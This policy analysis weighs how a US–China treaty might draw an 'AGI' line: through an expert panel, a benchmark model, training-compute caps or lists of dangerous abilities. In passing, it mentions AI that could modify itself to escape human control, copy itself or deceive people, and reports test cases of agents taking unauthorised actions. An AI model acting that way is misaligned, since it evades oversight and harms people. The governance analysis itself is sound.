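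An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control systems unrealistic and says it is crucial to identify "mutually acceptable red lines". Such lines would depend on the AI's task. For example, a rule that software may sort radar data but may not issue a launch order would apply equally to a weak system and a very powerful one, so nobody would have to decide whether either is AGI.

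Trump went further than Bessent but gave few details. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have safeguards on AI, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Realitatea did not list AI among the subjects of the declaration that Trump and Xi made with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, during the same trip.

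The announcement was nevertheless a change for Trump. On 24 September, during the Washington summit, he had said he expected no moves towards guardrails and wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His position shifted that far in two months, so it could shift again in either direction. Reuters reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

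### Liu Chong's case against a single threshold

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security. He has argued that no single threshold can permanently divide safe AI from unsafe AI. He recommends that the United States and China develop shared terms for the risks and scale their responses to the seriousness of each risk.

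His position fits what happened to the tests of 2025 and 2026, which were nearly impossible for AI systems at first and nearly solved within months. It also fits some American thinking about the incident channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which implies that lesser incidents need not. A full scheme of this kind might require a message between technical staff if an agent strayed into a foreign company's website, and a call between ministers if one reached a power grid.

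A graded scheme, however, needs more definitions than a single threshold. With four grades, there are three boundaries to argue about. Each argument would matter less, because a mistake at one boundary might only send a message to the wrong official. The scheme sets out how governments should respond as the risks grow, but unlike an AGI treaty, it lets them keep building unless one of the grades is a prohibition. Schelling's doubts about stopping partway along a scale apply here too.

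Liu Chong's view is not official Chinese policy, though his institute's position makes it more informative than an ordinary academic's. Scholars at Tsinghua University are similarly practical. One, as summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic and prefers narrow work where the two countries' interests overlap. Her examples include exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, a way of communicating about incidents, and "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks", which is the closest any of these proposals comes to the problem of defining AGI.

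### What the official words mean

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means something like "general-purpose" or "universal", so the term can also refer to general-purpose AI, meaning any system that people can use for many different tasks. ChatGPT has been general-purpose in this sense since its release in 2022, when hardly anyone considered it AGI.

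In official Chinese statements, *tongyong rengong zhineng* could plausibly mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to its development and for efforts to prevent its risks. An American reader might conclude that China's leaders had joined a race to AGI, but they may only have meant that China needed models like the one that had made OpenAI famous a few months earlier. The Politburo did not define the term, and the context does not settle which meaning it intended.

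Other official plans make the second reading more likely. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025 by China's cabinet, the State Council, calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet those targets with systems much weaker than AGI, and could miss them badly even if one of its laboratories had built AGI.

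Chinese writers can be precise about the term. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an English article from Tsinghua, uses "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" in discussing the new dialogue. A treaty could similarly add a definition to the Chinese term. Without a definition, an agreement with two equally authoritative texts could ban AGI in English and general-purpose AI in Chinese. China could then accuse the United States of a breach over almost any leading model, and the United States could cite the English text in its defense.

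American official texts sometimes define their terms, but not consistently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI in its 2024 annual report. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal testing. The table compares these two definitions with the White House's usage.

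| American source | Term | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Review Commission, 2024 | AGI | Equal or exceed people in all cognitive domains, and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, work autonomously for long stretches, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control |
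| White House, 2026 | Super intelligence | Nothing in particular, since the term covers AI in general |

The commission's definition of AGI requires greater mental ability than the senators' definition of superintelligence, although "superintelligence" normally means the more capable system. Suppose a system equalled ordinary people at most tasks, could work alone for months, and might be able to rewrite itself to avoid supervision. It would be superintelligence under the bill but not AGI under the commission's definition, because plenty of human experts would still be better than it at something. The bill's definition also includes autonomy and self-modification, which the commission's leaves out.

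The sources also differ in their aims. The commission recommended that Congress fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that approach or reach AGI, so that it can prepare to adopt them and manage their risks. The senators' bill would have the government watch for superintelligence and advise Congress on how to control it. So far, the American state has treated AGI as something to race towards or prepare for, rather than as a point at which development should stop.

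### Does either government want an AGI line?

Neither government has publicly proposed AGI as a treaty threshold. The American objections go well beyond definitions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, welcomed the new dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

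China's public statements are more supportive of international governance than those of the United States, but Xi's call to keep AI under human control sets no limit on how capable AI may become. When Trump said in September that he wanted to leave superintelligence where it was, he added, "That is China's position also." He had an interest in saying so, and Beijing might have put it differently. Still, the Chinese account of the summit contains no commitment by either country to slow down.

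Both governments also have reasons to avoid agreeing to a line, however it is defined. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader that stopped at AGI would give up the chance to extend its lead. A follower might welcome that, but it would worry that the treaty would keep it in second place, or that the leader had already crossed the line in secret. McGuire suspects that September's limited results may be close to the most the two governments can currently achieve. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

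That could change. CNA reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and some of them, like Ansari, want to stop superintelligence. Congress can pass a domestic limit without China, although a president who opposed it could veto it. A serious accident might also change opinion in both capitals faster than any negotiation. If it did, the two governments would probably start with the accident and the kind of system that caused it, and they might not need to decide whether that system was AGI.

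## Can an AGI line be made precise, or should something replace it?

Two governments that wanted to stop short of AGI could keep the term and appoint someone to apply it, or they could set the limit in other terms, such as a named model, an amount of training compute or a list of dangerous abilities. Each alternative has to meet the same four requirements as "AGI": both governments have to think of the line, they have to put it in the same place, each has to see when the other crosses it, and a crossing has to matter enough to provoke a response.

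### Appoint a judge

A treaty could leave AGI undefined and let a joint panel of experts decide which systems count. Neither government could then rely on its preferred definition. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. A panel set up by states would need the power to open a case itself or at a rival's request.

It would also need access to the models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) distinguish testers who use a model as an ordinary customer would from those who can examine its inner workings or retrain it. They want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to have the second kind of access. But an institute may be able to run such tests only on models built in its own country, so China, for example, would have to rely on an American institute's tests of American models.

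The experts would also need a question they could answer. Finke considers asking a council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without a treaty. Governments might reject the council's answer because they were more worried about unemployment, for example, or because they were less cautious. They could reject an answer to "Is this system AGI?" even more easily, since each could find respected experts outside the panel who disagreed.

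The voting rule can affect whether a system is banned more than the evidence does. Suppose seven experts independently judge a borderline system, and each is as likely to call it AGI as not. The table gives the chance that the system is banned under different voting rules.

| Votes needed for a finding | Legal unless the panel finds that it is AGI | Banned unless the panel finds that it is not AGI |
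|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 of 7 | 23% | 77% |
| 6 of 7 | 6% | 94% |
| 7 of 7 | 1% | 99% |

If a finding requires five of the seven votes, the same experts with the same evidence ban the system either about a quarter or about three quarters of the time, depending only on what happens when neither side gets five. If the system stays legal after a deadlock, vagueness favours the builder, who only has to keep the experts divided. If a deadlock bans the system, vagueness favours the rival, who could block a harmless medical system by persuading three of the experts.

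Experts chosen by governments would probably not vote independently. On a panel of three Americans, three Chinese and a neutral chair, a four-vote rule would let the chair decide every disputed case, so the governments would fight over who became chair. With a five-vote rule, every disputed case would end in deadlock and the default outcome would apply.

Existing treaties differ on whether an inspection goes ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes from a council of 51.

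AI researchers also disagree about whether a model should be allowed by default. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who would make developers show that it is safe. Britain's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. If that is right, a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's rule could forbid almost every advanced system, including many harmless ones.

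Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", in which AI safety institutes would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments would have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. Scholefield and colleagues do not say what should happen if the institutes cannot determine whether the risk is unacceptable, which is the case that matters most for a vague term like AGI.

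A panel would therefore settle where the line is, at least on paper. It would help detect crossings only if governments let it see their secret systems. Its rulings might also make a crossing matter more, since allies would find it easier to join sanctions after a joint panel had found a breach.

### Name an existing model

A treaty could instead forbid anything more capable than a named model, much as SALT II used the SS-19 to define a heavy missile. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has proposed a similar threshold. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it includes models with "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", although the group admits that this may be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict.

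Both governments could easily think of the same model without having to say whether it was AGI. They would still have to agree on what "more capable" meant, since a new system may write better software than the named model but worse poetry.

If the treaty forbade any system that beat the named model at anything, it would rule out almost every new system. On 100 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an improvement, a system no better than the named model would appear better on at least one 99 per cent of the time. If the treaty forbade only systems that were better at everything, a developer could comply by neglecting one minor skill. An average score would avoid both problems, but the parties would again have to argue over how much each ability should count.

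The drafters would also have to fix the harness and the budget for both systems, and preserve the named model for comparison. If it were a closed American model, China would have to trust an American company to supply the same version every year. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would be more practical. Each government could store a copy and use a digital fingerprint to check that the copies were identical.

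Each government would want the treaty to name a model just above its own best system and below its rival's. Naming GPT-4 would ban most of the leading chatbots now on sale, while naming a model from this year would permit systems that some researchers already call AGI. And because developers cannot reliably predict what a system will be able to do, a government might not learn that a system had crossed the line until training was complete.

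### Cap the training compute

Most proposals for an international agreement limit training compute, which a developer can calculate before starting, rather than drawing the line at AGI. The most detailed is the draft that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

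Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft requires the parties to presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. A government could not then defend itself by arguing that its system fell short of superintelligence. This deals well with denial, because the accuser has to prove only how much compute the developer used.

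Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what systems can do. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Their draft sets three limits, in numbers of operations:

- Above 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), it bans new training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
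- For further training of a model that already existed when the agreement began, the ban starts at 10²³.

Training runs below 10²² need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of that size in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft requires any larger cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, so a developer could not easily train a banned system on a few machines in a basement.

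The cap is deliberately low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, which would favour the country that had the best ones when the agreement began.

A numerical threshold still leaves some disputes about where the line is. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later refinements and the computing used to run the model. Developers can also make a training run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic, so Scher and colleagues specify two ways of counting operations and use whichever gives the higher total. Engineers can settle these narrow questions in a treaty annex, but they could not settle the definition of general intelligence that way.

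Schelling doubted that rivals could hold a limit partway along a scale, but he was mainly thinking of limits that nobody had negotiated. Governments that can talk to each other can agree on a number even if it marks no natural boundary. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

They would still have to choose the number, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Existing laws offer some reference points. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no leading AI developer of their own. It found that only the European Union and South Korea bring models within their rules by a measured capability threshold or by official designation.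 The others rely on written descriptions of the technology or of what it produces.

| Text | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | New training is banned |
| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | For AI safety institutes to set | Audits, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes a systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
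| President Biden's executive order, 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report to the government |
| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties concerning catastrophic risks and safety incidents |
| South Korea's AI law of 2025 and decree of 2026 | A capability threshold, or official designation | Duties to assess and manage risks |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | An unspecified level of computing and reasoning ability | Registration recommended |

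Under these laws and official texts, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to report or assess something, but none of them bans the model. A government that accepted 10²⁵ for that purpose might therefore not accept it as the point at which development must stop. The American and Chinese texts also offer little common ground, since the Chinese framework gives no figure.

Crossing the threshold might also seem too trivial to punish. If a laboratory used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and produced an ordinary chatbot, few governments would risk a crisis over it. The presumption in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent such leniency, but a government that privately thought the system harmless might still overlook the violation.

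### How a fixed cap loosens

The main cost of using compute as a proxy is that the same amount of it buys a better system every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap of C operations would after t years permit a system as good as one that would have needed this many at the start:

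effective compute = C × 3ᵗ

After two years, a cap of 10²⁴ would therefore permit the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. To offset this, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³.

The threshold for inspection would loosen in the same way. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 100 times as efficient after a little over four years. A run of 10²² operations, which no inspector has to approve, would then match the run of 10²⁴ that the treaty banned at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

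They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well. If this reduced the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to, say, 1.2, algorithms would take about 25 years to become 100 times as efficient. But the draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and two governments could disagree about whether a paper on faster chip design or better training data did so. A new technical body would draw the boundaries and keep a list of approved techniques. The compute cap removes much of the vagueness about AGI, but the ban on research brings some of it back because research is harder to measure than compute.

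The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Deadlock on the council therefore leaves the old number in place, which permits better systems every year. A government that wanted a looser limit would only have to keep rejecting changes. Deadlock has the opposite effect on a particular training run between 10²² and 10²⁴, because inspectors from both countries have to approve it. In that range, the draft favours whichever government wants to stop the run, even if its real aim is to hold back a commercial competitor.

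The drafters could reverse the default by making the cap fall automatically unless both governments agreed to keep it. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about nine days, so inspectors would have to look for very small clusters as well as large data centres.

A cap on training also misses improvements that leave the model unchanged. A better harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test without any further training. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute cap, and is more concerned with when to relax the cap. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a government that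 wanted to resume training could end the agreement by rejecting any proposed conditions and then refusing the extension, so here too the default would favour one side.

### List the dangerous abilities

A list of forbidden abilities would come closer to what governments fear. Katalina Hernandez (2025) argued for such a list in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, after seeing campaigners define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She wrote that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that a ban defined only by extinction would be unenforceable because it would not apply until everyone was dead.

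Her argument is too strong if taken literally. A ban on systems that *could* cause extinction applies before they do so, just as a law can forbid a bridge that could collapse. But while engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, nobody can show in advance that a particular AI system could destroy humanity. In practice, a court or a rival might therefore have no evidence until it was too late.

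Hernandez proposed strict liability for dangerous abilities that come before a catastrophe. A developer would be liable for building a system with such an ability, even if the developer intended no harm and caused none. Her tentative examples were a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. She wanted thresholds as exact as those in nuclear arms control, where she mentioned bans on tests of any yield and thresholds of 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, and 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres for missiles.

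These precedents are less clear-cut than she suggests. The zero-yield standard is only an interpretation of the test-ban treaty. The quantities of plutonium and uranium are planning figures for inspectors, and the missile limits come from an export-control arrangement that is not a treaty. Governments have still found such figures useful, but plutonium is much easier to measure than an AI system's ability to deceive.

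Hernandez feared that a loosely drafted ban would become an ordinary product-safety rule. She compared the likely result to corporate tax planning, in which companies obey the letter of the law but avoid perhaps 80 per cent of the tax it was meant to collect. Companies might also treat fines as a business cost. Schwab and colleagues found that rules in the places they studied forbid particular uses of AI nearly four times as often as they forbid particular abilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until somebody has misused a system. This gives some support to Hernandez's concern about timing.

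One reader of Hernandez's post doubted that most proposals define AGI by its outcome, since those he had seen limited compute or chips. She conceded that her claim had probably been too broad. Another reader pointed out that a campaign's name for a law need not match the legal text. The law Americans called the assault weapons ban, for example, listed particular guns and features, and banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. Hernandez agreed that campaigns could use simple phrases, as long as campaigners had a precise answer when a lawmaker asked for one.

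The same law also shows how a precise definition can fail. A third commenter argued that many of the listed features concerned a gun's military appearance, while equally powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI abilities could fail in the same way if it included abilities that are easy to measure and left out the ones that make a system dangerous.

That commenter thought the resolve of leaders mattered more than the wording, because if the leaders of the United States and China believed that superintelligence would kill their own children, they would forbid everything on a list and any new route it missed. Hernandez replied that a company's lawyers would work from the signed text and look for ways around it. They may both be right, Hernandez about companies and the commenter about governments. Companies look for loopholes in laws, but a government that expected an attack would not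 feel safe just because its lawyers had found one.

Another reader proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that any system would count as AGI unless its developer could verify that it could not be dangerous. Critics replied that the same logic would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. A treaty could soften the rule by exempting a list of obviously safe systems, such as those trained only on protein structures, but its drafters would have to keep the list up to date.

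Of all the repairs, a list of abilities best meets the requirement that crossing the line should matter. A government would have good reason to react if its rival built a system that could copy itself and attack power grids without human help, whether or not anyone called it AGI. The parties could also match the response to the danger, as Liu Chong recommends.

An AGI line does worst on visibility, because nobody can observe an ability until someone has built a system and tested it. By then the builder already has the system, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people.

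Finke notes that nobody has a specification of capability levels that would withstand deliberate evasion, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid. For example, a system that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its software or help a spy break in. But a tester can check whether a system can copy itself to another computer without help, so a dispute over that should be easier to settle than a dispute over general intelligence.

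### Reasons to stay vague

Diplomats sometimes choose vague words on purpose, a practice they call constructive ambiguity, whereas all these repairs assume that precision helps. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledged" in the English text the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". Each government could rely on its own reading, and a demand for one exact meaning might have prevented the agreement.

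An AGI treaty might also need vague wording. Negotiators who insisted on a number would have to reveal which of their future systems they wanted to protect, and might never agree. The two governments could at least begin inspections and regular meetings under a vague text, and might find it easier to agree on numbers later.

Broad wording can also keep a treaty applicable as technology changes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, without listing them. Its members did not have to amend that ban when scientists learned to engineer genes. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the convention, so broad wording did not remove the need for inspection. Scher and colleagues also defined AI broadly, because a ban on machine learning alone would have let researchers pursue superintelligence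 by some other method.

Vague rules are also harder to evade. In a reply to Hernandez, a lawyer in Tokyo described how Japan's tax authority deals with companies that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. It keeps some limits unclear and decides when a company has gone too far. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer thought an AI authority could work the same way. Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to another country.

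Private companies sometimes prefer vagueness too. A company that has agreed to buy another can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change", which contracts rarely define with a number. In a 2010 article, "Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design", the law professors Albert Choi and George Triantis argued that this can suit both companies. A precise test, such as a 20 per cent fall in profits, might let the buyer withdraw over a harmless dip but not after a real disaster. Litigating a vague clause is expensive, so a buyer has reason to invoke it only when the buyer has a good case.

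Some of this applies to states. Accusing a rival of building AGI might lead to sanctions or a military crisis, and that risk would discourage frivolous accusations. But rival states have no authority above them to settle the matter, as taxpayers and merging companies do. Schwab and colleagues found that three quarters of the binding laws they studied impose duties without defining general-purpose AI. That is tolerable within a country, where regulators and judges can supply a definition.

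The compromise over Taiwan has also depended on neither government forcing the other to choose one reading. Under an AGI limit, they would have to choose as soon as one of them built a borderline system. Vagueness would therefore help most at the signing but would be most dangerous a few years later, when AI had improved and the governments had more to lose by giving way.

### AGI as the purpose of a treaty

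A treaty could state in its opening that the parties intend to prevent AGI, then limit compute, chips and particular abilities in its binding articles. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does much the same with superintelligence, which appears in the preamble and first article. Later articles limit how many operations a developer may use and how many chips it may keep outside a declared facility.

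Governments protected the ozone layer in two stages. They stated the aim and agreed to do research in the Vienna Convention of 1985, then set limits for named chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Finke takes the convention as a model for AI, but because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would impose binding restrictions from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

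A treaty's stated purpose can matter legally, because international law requires states to interpret a treaty in light of its object and purpose. Suppose a treaty capped each training run at 10²⁴ operations, and a laboratory trained five specialised systems with 9 × 10²³ operations each and then connected them. Every run would be legal. If the treaty's stated purpose was to prevent AGI, a rival could object that the combined system defeated that purpose. Without such a statement, its complaint would be much weaker.

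The same clause could also let a government accuse a rival of violating the treaty when the rival had respected every limit. The drafters could prevent this by stating that only a breach of the binding articles counts as a violation. A government that thought its rival was approaching AGI could then demand a meeting and propose tighter limits, but it could not punish the rival or leave the treaty on that ground alone. The two governments would still argue about what AGI was, but neither could use that argument to excuse its own breach or to accuse the other of one falsely.

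Even a statement of purpose would need to explain its terms, because the Chinese term for AGI and the White House's "super intelligence" can both cover ordinary chatbots. A sentence describing the systems the two governments feared would be enough, and it could be looser than a definition used to decide whether either government had broken the treaty.
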